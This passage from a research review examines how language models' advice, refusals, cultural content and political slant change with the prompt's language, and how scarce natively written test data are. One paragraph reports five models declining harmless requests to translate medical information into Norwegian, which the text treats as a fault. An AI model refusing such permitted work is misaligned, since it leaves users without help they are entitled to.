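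Refusals complicate the comparison because they change which answers go into the average. Zahraei and colleagues report that prompting in local languages raised refusals under one framing and lowered them under the other. On the 29 most sensitive questions, however, their published average refusal rates fell under both, from 24.1% to 16.2% when models played a local person and from 17.6% to 16.4% when they described an average local person. Any increase must therefore come from the less sensitive questions. The decline on the sensitive ones is consistent with English safety training carrying over poorly to other languages.

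If a model refuses a difficult question in English and answers it badly in Arabic, its Arabic average falls even though it gave less information in English. Comparing only the questions that a model answered in both languages would remove this distortion. Refusals can't explain much in the study of everyday norms, where GPT-5 declined 0.24% of requests in the main data collection and the other three models declined none.

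## Comparing advice and other open-ended answers

Many requests have neither a correct answer nor a survey to compare the answer with. If someone asks how to stop a father-in-law from walking into the house unannounced, a model's Korean and English replies can both be sensible and still give different advice. Researchers therefore compare the replies with each other on content, length, warmth and advice.

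A study can produce hundreds of thousands of replies, so another model usually rates them, and its ratings may be biased by language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested three reward models, which developers use in training to score a model's answers, and found a bias towards lower-resource languages. Language alone accounted for 0.7% to 5.5% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and the type of task. At 5.5%, the average score for a language typically lies about 0.23 standard deviations (the square root of 0.055) from the overall average. Many reported differences between languages are about that size.

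Translating every reply into English before rating it avoids this bias. But translation can remove the politeness or warmth that the judge is supposed to measure.

### The language of the question and the language of the reply

Switching to a native-language prompt usually changes two things at once, because the model then both reads and writes in the local language. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, varied them separately. They put 68 questions about ethics, culture, social life and health to five models, in English and Norwegian, and asked for replies in each language. The average replies had this many words:

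| | Reply in English | Reply in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 428 | 204 |
| Question in Norwegian | 268 | 345 |

Replies were shorter when they were in a different language from the question. English replies were 37% shorter when the question was in Norwegian, and Norwegian replies were 41% shorter when the question was in English. Averaged across the table, a mismatch shortened replies by 150 words. Replying in Norwegian instead of English shortened them by 74 words, and asking in Norwegian instead of English shortened them by 9.

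The mismatch therefore seems to matter more than either language, but the wording of the prompts could also explain the result. Only the mixed prompts began with an instruction about the reply, such as "answer in Norwegian:", and models may write less whenever a prompt starts this way. Adding "answer in English:" to the all-English prompts, and its equivalent to the all-Norwegian ones, would test this.

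A length cap also cut some replies short, most often Norwegian replies to Norwegian questions. Without the cap, the 41% difference would probably be larger. The difference also varied greatly between models. When the question was in English, GPT-4o's replies averaged 543 words in English and 157 in Norwegian, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's averaged 171 and 126.

The four versions of each reply scored as similar on an automatic measure of meaning, but this measure can miss details that matter to the user. When asked which brands of infant formula to buy, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended Similac, Enfamil and other American brands in its English reply. Adding a request to reply in Norwegian to the same English question was enough for the model to list "recommended brands in Norway" and tell the user to check for compliance with Norwegian health rules.

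### Five ways to ask for the same advice

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, with 150 each about work, friends, relationships and family. They left out questions tagged with a country. A translation model put the rest into 12 other languages, and eight models answered them under five conditions:

- **English:** The model gets the original question and answers in English.
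- **Back-translated:** The question goes into the other language and back into English before the model sees it. This shows how much translating the question changes the answer.
- **Local question, English reply:** The model reads the question in, say, Korean and answers in English.
- **Local question and reply:** The model answers in Korean and then translates its own answer into English.
- **Persona:** The model gets the original English question, preceded by "You are a native Korean speaker", and answers in English.

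GPT-4o rated the English texts for style and for practical guidance, such as planning what to say and anticipating the consequences. In a separate task, each model chose among confronting the problem directly, withdrawing, and taking a less direct approach. The first two results columns below show differences from the English condition, in standard deviations.

| Condition | Attention to feelings and relationships | Practical guidance | Chose confrontation |
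|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 34.1% |
| Back-translated | −0.07 | −0.09 | 35.4% |
| Local question, English reply | −0.12 | −0.32 | 30.1% |
| Local question and reply | −0.38 | −0.54 | 28.8% |
| Persona | −0.59 | −0.98 | 32.3% |

Comparing the middle three rows shows that the question's language mainly affected what the models recommended, while the reply's language mainly affected how they put it. Reading the question in the local language lowered confrontation by 5.3 points, and the instruction to reply in that language lowered it by another 1.3. Attention to feelings fell by only 0.05 with the question but by 0.26 with the reply. Practical guidance fell by about the same amount at each step.

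The result for tone is less certain, because only the local-language replies were translated before GPT-4o rated them. Translation may account for some of the lost warmth. Translating the English replies into Korean and back, then rating them again, would show how much. The result for choice of action doesn't have this problem, because the models answered with a fixed label.

The translated questions may also sound unlike anything a native speaker would ask. For each question, Won and Hu generated 32 translations and favoured those that changed least when translated back into English. For "How can I ask my parents to respect my privacy?", this method selected a Korean version with the plain word for parents (부모) and an ending suited to an essay. It rejected one with the respectful word (부모님) and a polite, conversational ending. Both translate back into nearly the same English sentence, so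 the back-translated condition can't detect the difference, but the tone of the question could well affect advice about parents.

Answers shifted away from confrontation most in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 10 points below the back-translated condition, and least in German, Dutch and Swedish, at about 3 points below. This fits the common view that East Asian norms favour indirectness. But the East Asian translations also scored worse than the Germanic ones on the automatic quality check, so awkwardly translated questions may explain part of the pattern.

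The shift also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation 38.4% of the time with back-translated questions and 19.3% with local ones, while Gemma-4-31B went only from 48.9% to 46.3%. Such different results would be surprising if the shift came simply from norms common in each language's text, since both models probably learned from a lot of the same text.

### Why a persona is no substitute

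Telling a model to be a native speaker is easier than translating, and researchers who use models to simulate people often do it. In Won and Hu's results, this persona produced only about a third of the shift away from confrontation that came from asking and answering in the local language, but it produced a larger shift in attention to feelings. It also made the wording more positive by 0.18 standard deviations, whereas the local-language replies were no more positive than the English ones. Because the mismatch differs across these measures, no single correction could turn one kind of answer into the other.

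In one example, a user complained that her boyfriend always says "I didn't mean to" when she gives him feedback. GPT-5.5's Korean reply suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. Answering in English as a "native Korean speaker", it suggested asking him to take responsibility and warning him that otherwise they were "not solving anything".

The persona did preserve some differences between languages. Languages with more confrontation in local-language answers often had more in persona answers too. The direction of the main differences stayed the same when Won and Hu reworded the persona, dropped the poorer translations, or had Claude Sonnet 5 repeat most of GPT-4o's work on a sample.

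The loss of practical guidance is harder to interpret. The English and persona prompts included an instruction to give only the direct answer, without explanation. The paper's template for local-language prompts includes the same instruction, but its list of the wording used in each language has only "Answer" or "Answer in English". If that list is complete, the instruction may be part of the reason the persona answers are less detailed than the local-language ones. It can't explain why the English answers gave the most guidance, since the English prompts included it too.

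The study also doesn't show that local-language answers are closer to what Koreans or Swedes would advise, because no native speakers answered the questions, as Won and Hu acknowledge. On surveys of values, naming the culture in English often worked at least as well as using its language. A persona might also do better on some of these questions, but nobody has checked.

### Quality and cultural content

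*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* tested whether the answers were also worse. It used 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, with no cultural details in the requests. Five small and mid-sized open models answered each one ten times in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. A judge model, Command A, scored each answer out of five in its original language. Every model did best in English, and the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

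To check the judge, the team translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, even though the judge read them in Hindi. This is good evidence that the Hindi answers really were worse. The team didn't repeat the check for Swahili or Hebrew, where the judge may be less reliable. The team also chose the judge's settings using answers that another model had written to deserve each score from one to five, so no human confirmed what counted as a good answer.

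To compare cultural content, *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* translated all the answers into English and had a model label each one as Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. The model gave most answers the label associated with their original language. It couldn't choose "none of these", so it had to pick a culture even for answers with almost no cultural content, and it could have based that choice on traces of translation. Translating English answers into Hindi and back would test whether such traces lead the model to label them Indian.

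The team checked its result on *CulturalBench*, a set of factual questions about customs around the world. It translated more than 750 of them, covering 29 regions, into the other five languages and tested one model, Qwen3-14B. Accuracy differed significantly between languages, but it didn't differ significantly between English versions of the questions with different random strings of characters added. This rules out the possibility that any change to a prompt would make the scores vary as much. It doesn't establish that the questions' cultural content mattered, because there were no culture-agnostic questions for comparison.

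Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, avoided asking a judge for an overall opinion. They had seven models write texts of about 50 words in 13 languages, for example about a person from China having dinner. GPT-4o-mini picked out the dishes, books or clothes in each text, and a program matched them to Wikidata, a public database that gives each item the same number in every language. "Peking duck" and 北京烤鸭 therefore count as one dish. The method gives four scores:

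- **Granularity:** how specific the items are, so that a named dish scores higher than "vegetables"
- **Diversity:** how many different items appear
- **Culture specificity:** the share of items that come from the country in question
- **Consensus:** the items that two languages have in common, divided by all the items that appear in either

Models tended to show more cultural awareness in English, the opposite of what one would expect if the local language gave the best access to local detail. The database may partly explain this. When the program found no match in the language of the text, it tried English, so it could miss a local dish that had no entry in its own language. Mentioning famous national items also raises the scores. A model that mentions Peking duck in every Chinese dinner gets full marks for specificity, though most people in China eat plainer food on weekdays. Veselovsky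 and colleagues similarly found that naming the country in their story prompts made the stories more stereotypical.

### What users of 20 languages receive

All of these experiments gave models the same questions or templates in each language. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* instead looked at what users had actually asked. It sampled 309,815 conversations involving subjective tasks, held with three Claude models in the 20 most common languages on the company's website. Each combination of model and language had about 5,000 conversations.

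Claude labelled each conversation for the presence or absence of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy. A statistical method then looked for values that tend to appear together and reduced them to four axes:

| Axis | Languages at the extremes |
|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English |
| Warmth or rigour | Warmest in Hindi and Arabic, most rigorous in English and Russian |
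| Depth or brevity | More depth in English, more brevity in Arabic |
| Candour or execution | More candid about its own errors in Dutch, more focused on results in Indonesian |

The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in values between conversations, and language accounts for only part of that 15%.

People use Claude for different things in different languages, so Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. The last adjustment is strict because it removes any difference that comes from Claude responding in kind. If Hindi speakers write more warmly, for example, the analysis leaves only the warmth in Claude's answers beyond what those users' values would predict.

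These controls can't make the requests identical. Two people who ask for feedback on a business plan may differ in experience, or in how finished the plan is, and still fall under the same task and topic. The labelling may also vary by language. Anthropic describes Claude's warmth in Hindi and Arabic partly in terms of polite language, and Hindi speakers have to choose a level of politeness whenever they say "you". A labeller could mistake a feature of the grammar for a value. Anthropic could test both possibilities by giving Claude the same business plans in Hindi and Russian, which would take a small fraction of the effort of the original study.

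The observational study has an advantage over the experiments because its Hindi questions came from people who chose to write in Hindi, while the experiments used machine-translated questions from an American forum.

### Politics: culture or training text?

Political answers also change with the language. In *State media control influences large language models*, the *Nature* study that Osmonbekov reported on, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 the same open-ended questions in Chinese and English. They translated each pair of answers into a single language, and nine research assistants chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government without knowing which was which. The assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, so Chinese answers were not simply more positive about everything.

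With a model as judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, higher than for the smaller models from the same companies. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

This could reflect a cultural difference, if people who write in Chinese think better of their government than people who write in English. Waight and colleagues argue for a narrower cause, that the state writes or selects much of the Chinese text that models learn from. In a large public collection of web text used for training, 1.64% of Chinese documents closely matched state-coordinated news. Among those mentioning particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

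They then trained Llama 2, a model that had seen little Chinese, on three kinds of Chinese text:

1. news articles that the government had scripted
2. other articles from state-controlled media, on the same topics and dates
3. ordinary web pages that matched neither

All three made the model's Chinese answers about China more favourable, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of answers were more favourable than the original model's. When Waight and colleagues asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

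The comparison between the first two kinds of text is the most informative, because both are in the same language and cover the same subject and period. Culture in general can't easily explain why scripted articles moved the model further than other Chinese articles about the same events. But the effect of ordinary web pages may partly reflect other influences, which are hard to separate from the state's. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that the government also affects how people and media outlets communicate, which changes the text available for training.

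The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared answers in English and the local language for 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. The local-language answers were more favourable to the government than the English ones where the press was less free, and about as favourable or slightly less so where it was freest. This suggests that local text does not always favour the home country. But the result is a correlation, and countries with a free press also differ in wealth and in how much of their language is online.

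The study therefore shows much more about what is in the training text than about culture. Showing a cultural effect would require evidence that the Chinese answers match what people in China believe. That evidence is hard to get because people there may not feel free to tell a pollster their views.

Prompting the same model in both languages also avoids the common problem of confusing the effect of language with the effect of the model's region. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English, and acknowledges that the two effects are hard to separate in that comparison.

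Political questionnaires resemble real use less than open questions do, but they show how unstable a model's position can be. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on 15 models and 33 languages in which changing the language moved scores on the Political Compass Test more than assigning the model a nationality did. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), changing the language often moved models by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass. Slovenian and Persian could move them about as much as French or German. A model playing a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that position than to its opposite in all 14 languages. The paper treats language as a source of measurement error rather than as proof that models adapt to a culture.

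Switzerland is a useful test because it has four national languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote in Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of votes, compared with only 50.0% for Mistral. Excluding the 42% of Romansh questions it refused, Mistral voted yes 82% of the time in Romansh, compared with 17% in German. A switch of country can't explain this, since every question was about Switzerland. Mistral's weak proficiency in Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers, is a more likely cause than those speakers' political views.

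### Good adaptation or unequal service

The studies differ in how much they can say about whether language caused a difference, and in who compared the answers:

| Study | Same questions in each language | Who or what compared the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Automatic measures of length and meaning |
| Won and Hu | Yes | Word counts and GPT-4o, reading English |
| *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* | Yes | Command A, reading the original language for quality |
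| Zhao and colleagues | Same templates | GPT-4o-mini and Wikidata |
| Anthropic | No, observed conversations | Claude |
| Waight and colleagues | Yes | Nine people for one experiment, models for the rest |

Only Waight and colleagues had people compare the answers, and those people judged political slant rather than usefulness. None of the studies asked speakers of a language which answer they preferred, so it is hard to say when a difference serves users well, though the content of the answers gives some indication.

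Local facts are the clearest case for adaptation. A parent in Oslo has no use for a list of American baby formulas, and someone who thinks a relative is having a stroke needs the local emergency number. But this works only if the user lives in the country the answer is meant for. A Norwegian in Texas would get the wrong list, so it helps that Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled its brands as being for Norway. The information also has to be right, or a local-looking answer can be worse than a foreign one. The first brand on Claude 3.5 Haiku's list was Nutrilett, which Norwegians know for diet shakes and meal replacements.

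A loss of practical help is much harder to defend, and it may have little to do with culture. In Won and Hu's data, when models read and answered in the local language, practical guidance fell by nearly the same amount in every group of languages, from 0.51 standard deviations in the Romance languages to 0.58 in the East Asian ones. Norms about giving advice surely differ more than that between Italy and Japan. The shift away from confrontation varied more, from about 3 points to 10, which is more like what we would expect if models were adapting to culture. In the same answers, then, models may be partly adapting to culture in what they recommend, while also serving users unequally in how well they explain how to do it.

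Refusals need a similar check. All 26 missing replies in the study by Nguyen and colleagues were to Norwegian prompts. Most involved two harmless requests to translate medical information into Norwegian, which all five models declined. Because the models are unrelated, this suggests a fault in the prompts or in the filters around the models rather than a cultural sensitivity. Either way, a Norwegian user would not have received an answer.

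Tone is more ambiguous. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. The Hindi speaker may expect softer wording from a polite adviser. But if the Hindi reply also leaves out a flaw that the Russian reply mentions, the Hindi speaker has received worse advice. Counting the flaws each reply mentions would distinguish softer wording from missing criticism, which neither a warmth score nor a similarity score can do. Anthropic says it isn't yet sure how much of the variation is desirable.

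Matching the most common text in a language is a poor standard for answers to contested political questions. People read Chinese in Taipei and Singapore as well as in Beijing, and many readers in Beijing would also want to know what the scripted news leaves out. An AI therefore shouldn't treat a question in Chinese about whether China is an autocracy as a request for the government's view.

The most direct test for advice and tone would be to show bilingual people who live in the country two answers to the same question, one from a prompt in the local language and one from an English prompt. A human translator would put the second answer into the local language. The raters would not know which was which, and would separately judge each answer's usefulness, correctness, and fit with local manners. If they preferred the local-language answer for its manners but the English one for its usefulness,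 developers would know to keep the difference in manners and fix the difference in usefulness.

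## How scarce culturally grounded test data are, and what making more takes

Most of the better tests suggested so far need questions that local people write in their own language, each with a matching English version. How scarce such questions are depends partly on what one counts.

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. A model extracted the details of each dataset from its paper, and people checked them. The team counted each dataset once for every language it covers. Of these dataset-language pairs, 56% are translations from English, 36% were written from the start in the language being tested, and 8% are partly adapted.

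In an earlier survey, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 2,024 research papers from 2021 to 2024 with benchmarks that were not only in English, and classed 61.4% of the benchmarks as untranslated. This seems to conflict with Uppadhyay and colleagues' result only because Wu and colleagues counted a benchmark once, however many languages it had. When Uppadhyay and colleagues counted datasets the same way, 53% were original and 35% were translations from English. Their two counts together imply that a translated dataset covers, on average, more than twice as many languages as an original one.

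The tests available in any one language are therefore likely to be mostly translations, especially if the language has few resources. About 20% of the pairs at the lowest resource level in the audit are natively authored, compared with about 40% at the highest.

Natively authored data can also have little to do with local culture. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, news and social media are the largest sources, at 17.0% and 13.3% of benchmarks, while health and law account for 4.5% and 3.8%. Classifying Swahili tweets as positive or negative, for example, tests a model's Swahili but little of its knowledge of Kenya.

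### Wide but thin coverage

The audit found the highest rates of cultural grounding in datasets for Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, where community projects have written new material. Datasets for Europe and East Asia rely most on translation. The choice of benchmarks may have influenced this result, since about 15 of the 51 are specifically for Indian languages and the list doesn't include *BLEnD* or *MultiLoKo*.

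Some regions are almost absent. Oceania has over 1,400 living languages, and the audit found test data in two of them.

Languages with some test data often have it for only a few of the 15 types of task in the audit. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 types, while the 160 languages at the three lowest levels typically have tests for one to three. At the lowest level, translation and sentiment or classification tasks make up over half the data. These tasks would not show whether a model gives a Quechua speaker worse advice in Quechua than in English.

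The audit reports only about 25 pairs of dataset and language for safety. This total looks too low, because the audit also reports that safety makes up 7% of the 360 pairs for the best-resourced languages, which is already about 25. But safety data are clearly scarce for the least-resourced languages, where they make up at most 1% of 178 pairs, or about two.

At least a fifth of the 219 languages in the audit appear in only one dataset, so there is no second dataset that could confirm a result in those languages. That holds by either count in the audit, which reports the share inconsistently. The abstract gives 36%, which would be 79 languages, while the main text counts 48, which is 22% but is printed as 37%. The abstract may be referring to languages found in a single benchmark, which can contain several datasets, but the discussion also uses 36% for single datasets, so the full text doesn't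 show which figure is right.

Readers also rarely learn whose knowledge a test represents. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks describe their annotators' backgrounds, and 17 report what the annotators earned.

### Why builders translate

With translation, a few writers can produce questions for many languages. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, has a translated part and a natively authored part. For the translated part, two English speakers wrote 109 questions, a model translated them into 131 languages and dialects, and native speakers corrected the results. The natively authored part needed 146 groups of authors, each of which had to think up at least 100 questions in their own language.

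Question writing itself can be cheap. The pilot of Samiksha, a project that collects questions from speakers of Indian languages, paid 10 rupees, or about 11 US cents, per question (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*). At that rate, the 810 health questions that people wrote from scratch cost 8,100 rupees, less than $100.

The pilot paid 20 rupees per judgement, so judging one answer from each of three models to every question would cost 48,600 rupees, six times as much as writing the questions. These figures leave out the cost of the staff who recruited and trained the writers, interviewed health organisations and reviewed the questions. Wu and colleagues put the cost of four years of multilingual benchmarks at over $11 million, but they assumed 10 cents per example, which is close to what Samiksha's writers earned per question and probably far too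 low for questions by experts.

Benchmark builders also avoid cultural content so that they can compare scores across languages. A difference between a model's Thai and Swahili scores is easier to interpret if the questions are the same, and a question about one society may not work in the other's language. When building MuBench, Han and colleagues removed 48,212 of 4.3 million samples (1.1%) that GPT-4o had flagged because translation had shifted their cultural context.

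The number of questions lost can be much larger, because one flag removes a question from all 61 languages. If each question had an independent 1% chance of being flagged in each language, about 90% of questions would survive in a benchmark with ten languages, but only 54% in one with 61. In MuBench, the cultural and quality filters together removed 28% of the questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and none from GPQA, a test of advanced science.

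This is a reasonable way to build a culture-agnostic control, but it removes the questions that a test of cultural knowledge needs, and each added language removes more.

Developers also make little use of the natively authored tests that exist. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the documents released with 23 recent models. In 35% of these releases, developers reported no multilingual test. Natively authored tests for African, Indian and Turkic languages almost never appeared in the documents. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that no benchmark has become standard among the major developers in India. They report results on different tests, which makes their models hard to compare.

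### Whether translated tests can stand in for native ones

The shortage would matter less if scores on translated tests could stand in for scores on tests originally written in the same language. Wu and colleagues tested something close to this by ranking 30 models on several benchmarks and comparing the rankings with votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. They measured agreement as a correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

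| Chinese benchmark | Origin | Correlation with users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths) | Translated | 0.86 |
| ARC (school science) | Translated | 0.82 |
| CMMLU (exams in many subjects) | Chinese exams | 0.68 |
| Global MMLU (exams in many subjects) | Translated | 0.49 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | Translated by machine | 0.47 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from comparing the three general exams that localised benchmarks are crucial. But two translated tests matched the votes better than the Chinese exams did, so the type of task mattered at least as much as where the questions came from. The evidence that local exams do better covers only one language. It is also imprecise, since with 30 models a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.72. Differences between the tests' correlations are less uncertain than this interval suggests, because the same models took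 every test.

Users' votes are also an imperfect measure of cultural knowledge. Most of the requests were for writing, programming or everyday reasoning, so a model can win votes in Chinese without knowing much about Chinese customs. To test directly whether translated questions can stand in for native ones, researchers could compare how models rank on both kinds of questions about the same society.

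### Cultural content in training data

Models may also see little cultural material in the later stages of training. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model to label which of 5.6 million pieces of text had cultural content, such as local food, holidays, norms or values. The text came from ten datasets, including training data, benchmarks and real conversations.

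| Dataset | Purpose or source | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web text for initial training | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Teaching models to follow instructions | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Making answers fit people's preferences | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Teaching step-by-step reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instructions written by a multilingual community | 68.0% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI models | 23.9% |

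Sahu and colleagues attribute the decline after initial training mainly to a change in subject matter. Maths, for example, makes up 42% of Dolci Instruct. If each subject in Dolci Instruct had the same cultural share as in the web text, a rough calculation from their figures puts the overall share at about 35%. The change in subject matter therefore explains a little over half of the fall from 65% to 12%.

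Much of the rest may come from how the team labelled the data. The model read the whole document for web text, but only the prompt for later training data. A long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line instruction. Comparing prompts with prompts is fairer, and in that comparison the share in Dolci Instruct is about half the share in real conversations.

The labels are rough, too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with human labels for culture ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. People didn't agree much better with each other. Labelling error could explain the difference between 12% and 18%, but probably not the much larger one between 12% and 0.8%.

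The team also added languages to each dataset one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. The share of cultural content stopped rising, but the number of places covered kept growing. So adding languages can teach a model about more places without increasing the cultural share of its training data. That share seems to depend more on who writes the data. Aya and Dolci Instruct both consist of instructions in over 100 languages, but the cultural share is more than five times as high in Aya, where volunteers wrote their own prompts.

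### The new supply

The case against calling these data scarce is that people are now producing them quickly. The exam questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* already cover 91 languages. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) adds six benchmarks for India, including one for cultural knowledge and one for factual accuracy in 16 languages. Four other recent projects, none of them among the 51 benchmarks in the audit, show what the new data can and can't do:

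| | Who wrote the questions | How people checked them | Size | Matched English version | Culture-agnostic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global PIQA* | Over 350 researchers, mostly speakers of the language | At least one native speaker, and usually more | 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, 59.9% of them culture-specific | Yes, for 126 varieties | Yes, 103 questions in 131 varieties |
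| IndQA | 261 Indian experts | Peer review and repeated corrections | 2,278 questions in 12 languages | Yes | None described |
| Samiksha (pilot) | 15 paid native speakers | Review and feedback by Karya, the organisation that recruited them | 810 original questions and 780 adapted from English, in three languages | Only for the adapted questions, and not an exact match | No |
| MultiNativQA | Native speakers supplied the starting queries | Manual annotation | About 64,000 question-answer pairs in seven languages | None described | None described |

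*Global PIQA* comes closest to what the comparison needs, but it has four problems. Its English versions are meant to show readers what a question is about, and most of those who corrected them are not professional translators. The cultural questions and the controls were translated in opposite directions, which would inflate the culture effect, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. Some leading models already average above 90%, which leaves little room for a gap. With about 60 cultural questions and 103 controls per language, the margin of error on the culture effect is roughly 16 points by the earlier formula.

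The answer formats also differ, with two options per cultural question and four per control question. In Lingala, the best models scored 92% on the controls and 72% on the natively authored cultural questions. *Global PIQA* interprets this drop as a sign of weak cultural knowledge. If models guess whenever they don't know, they knew about 89% of the control answers and 44% of the cultural ones, a gap of about 45 points rather than 20. But the Lingala cultural questions may also just be harder, since each group of question writers set its own level of difficulty.

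Even the control questions were hard to translate. One depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the languages use the same verb for both. Two questions about north, south, east and west had no equivalent in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language without words for these directions.

Experts wrote each question in IndQA with an ideal answer, an English translation and a list of points that a good answer should include (OpenAI, *Introducing IndQA*, 2025). OpenAI then kept only the questions that most of its strongest models answered badly. If it ran this check in the Indian languages, as seems likely, the selection would distort comparisons between those languages and English. Models sometimes fail a question by chance, and the filter would select for such failures only in the Indian-language version. The same models could then appear to do better in English even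 if they were equally good in both. Models from other companies would be less affected. OpenAI warns against comparing scores between languages, since each has different questions.

Samiksha's questions come closest to what users might ask. In one, a Kannada speaker with dengue fever wants to know whether eating papaya leaves helps, as some people claim. Hamna and colleagues provided no reference answers because such questions often have no single right one, so people have to judge every new model's answers. AI judges were a poor substitute. The two judges' ratings correlated at only about 0.13 with people's ratings, compared with 0.40 with each other.

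The 15 writers were between 19 and 36 years old, and 14 of them had studied beyond high school. One of their topics was senior care, so some questions reflect what younger people think older people need. Other benchmarks have similar limits. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) cites a survey of 105 benchmarks, which found that they concentrate heavily on majority populations and dominant languages.

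According to Karya, Samiksha has since grown to over 20,000 questions, and *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, extends the evaluation to 11 languages. *NativQA* (2025) introduced MultiNativQA, which covers 18 topics in nine regions. Some languages now have enough natively authored material to test how well models answer local questions. Measuring the effect of the prompt's language also requires matched English versions and controls, which are still rare. *CaLMQA* (2025) does include both culture-specific and culture-agnostic questions, in 23 languages, and found more factual errors in answers to the culture-specific ones.

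### What AI can save

AI can write questions far faster than people. *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) used a model to produce 1.2 million questions about Wikipedia articles in 306 languages. *Global PIQA* drew its final set from 29,100 questions written by people.

But Smart's 156 human raters covered only 30 of the languages, about five people for each, and they rated how natural the questions sounded. Their average rating was better than "mostly natural" in every language they checked. The other 276 languages remain unchecked, and a natural-sounding question can still be wrong or have nothing to do with local life. The questions also test reading rather than cultural knowledge, because the model being tested receives the article, which contains the answer word for word.

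When people check AI-written questions, they may reject most of them. Sixteen of the 146 groups that contributed to *Global PIQA* started from AI drafts. Only two reported what share they kept; one kept 14.6% and the other 22.0%. At those rates, native speakers would have to read about 450 to 690 drafts to get 100 usable questions. A group working in Tamil found the drafts consistently inadequate, and one working in Azerbaijani used none of them.

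Drafting questions with AI also creates a bias that later checks can't remove. A model can write questions only about customs it knows something about. Reviewers can correct its mistakes, but they won't see questions about customs it has never come across, and those questions would reveal the largest gaps in its knowledge.

AI saves more work when it drafts translations for people to correct. Global PIQA left about half of its machine translations into English unchanged. Corrections to translations from English changed an average of 25 characters per question, but 274 in Ekpeye. AI therefore saves the least work in some of the languages that most need new data.

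Another option is for AI to write the training data and people to write the test. For *UPDESH* (2025), researchers generated training data in 13 Indian languages, then compared the resulting models on 4,399 questions they had collected from local people using Samiksha's method. Any errors or clichés in the generated data would therefore not carry over into the test.

### Public tests wear out

Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven models for signs that they had memorised published questions. They reworded each question nine times and checked whether the models did better on the original, using nine datasets, each in several languages. The signs were common in older datasets. The test flagged 67.9% of model-language combinations for PAWS-X (2019) and 45.5% for MGSM (2022), but 1.0% for INCLUDE (2024).

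The low figure for INCLUDE is only somewhat reassuring for studies that rely on its questions. Chance alone should cross the threshold for a flag about 5% of the time, so a rate of 1% suggests that the method is too cautious to detect mild cases.

Researchers sometimes train models on these questions openly. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on Arabic data that included MultiNativQA and ArabicMMLU, one of the exam collections that earlier sections relied on for cultural questions. This is a legitimate way to study training data, but neither dataset can fairly test those models afterward. The supply of usable tests can therefore shrink even as more datasets are published.

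### A specification for the missing dataset

The earlier six-cell design measures both the culture effect and whether English helps with facts about Britain. Measuring the culture effect alone takes only four groups of questions: local questions written in the local language, local questions written in English, and culture-agnostic questions written in each. With 400 questions per group, the margin of error for one model and one country is about five points.

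| Feature | Specification | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Twelve pairs of country and language at different resource levels, including two countries that share a language | Mistaking an effect of one country for an effect of its language |
| Questions per pair | 400 in each of the four groups, with the same English-written controls for every pair | Margins of error too wide to detect a moderate effect |
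| Writers | At least 20 residents per country, of different ages, regions and levels of education, with their backgrounds and pay published | A test of what a few young graduates know |
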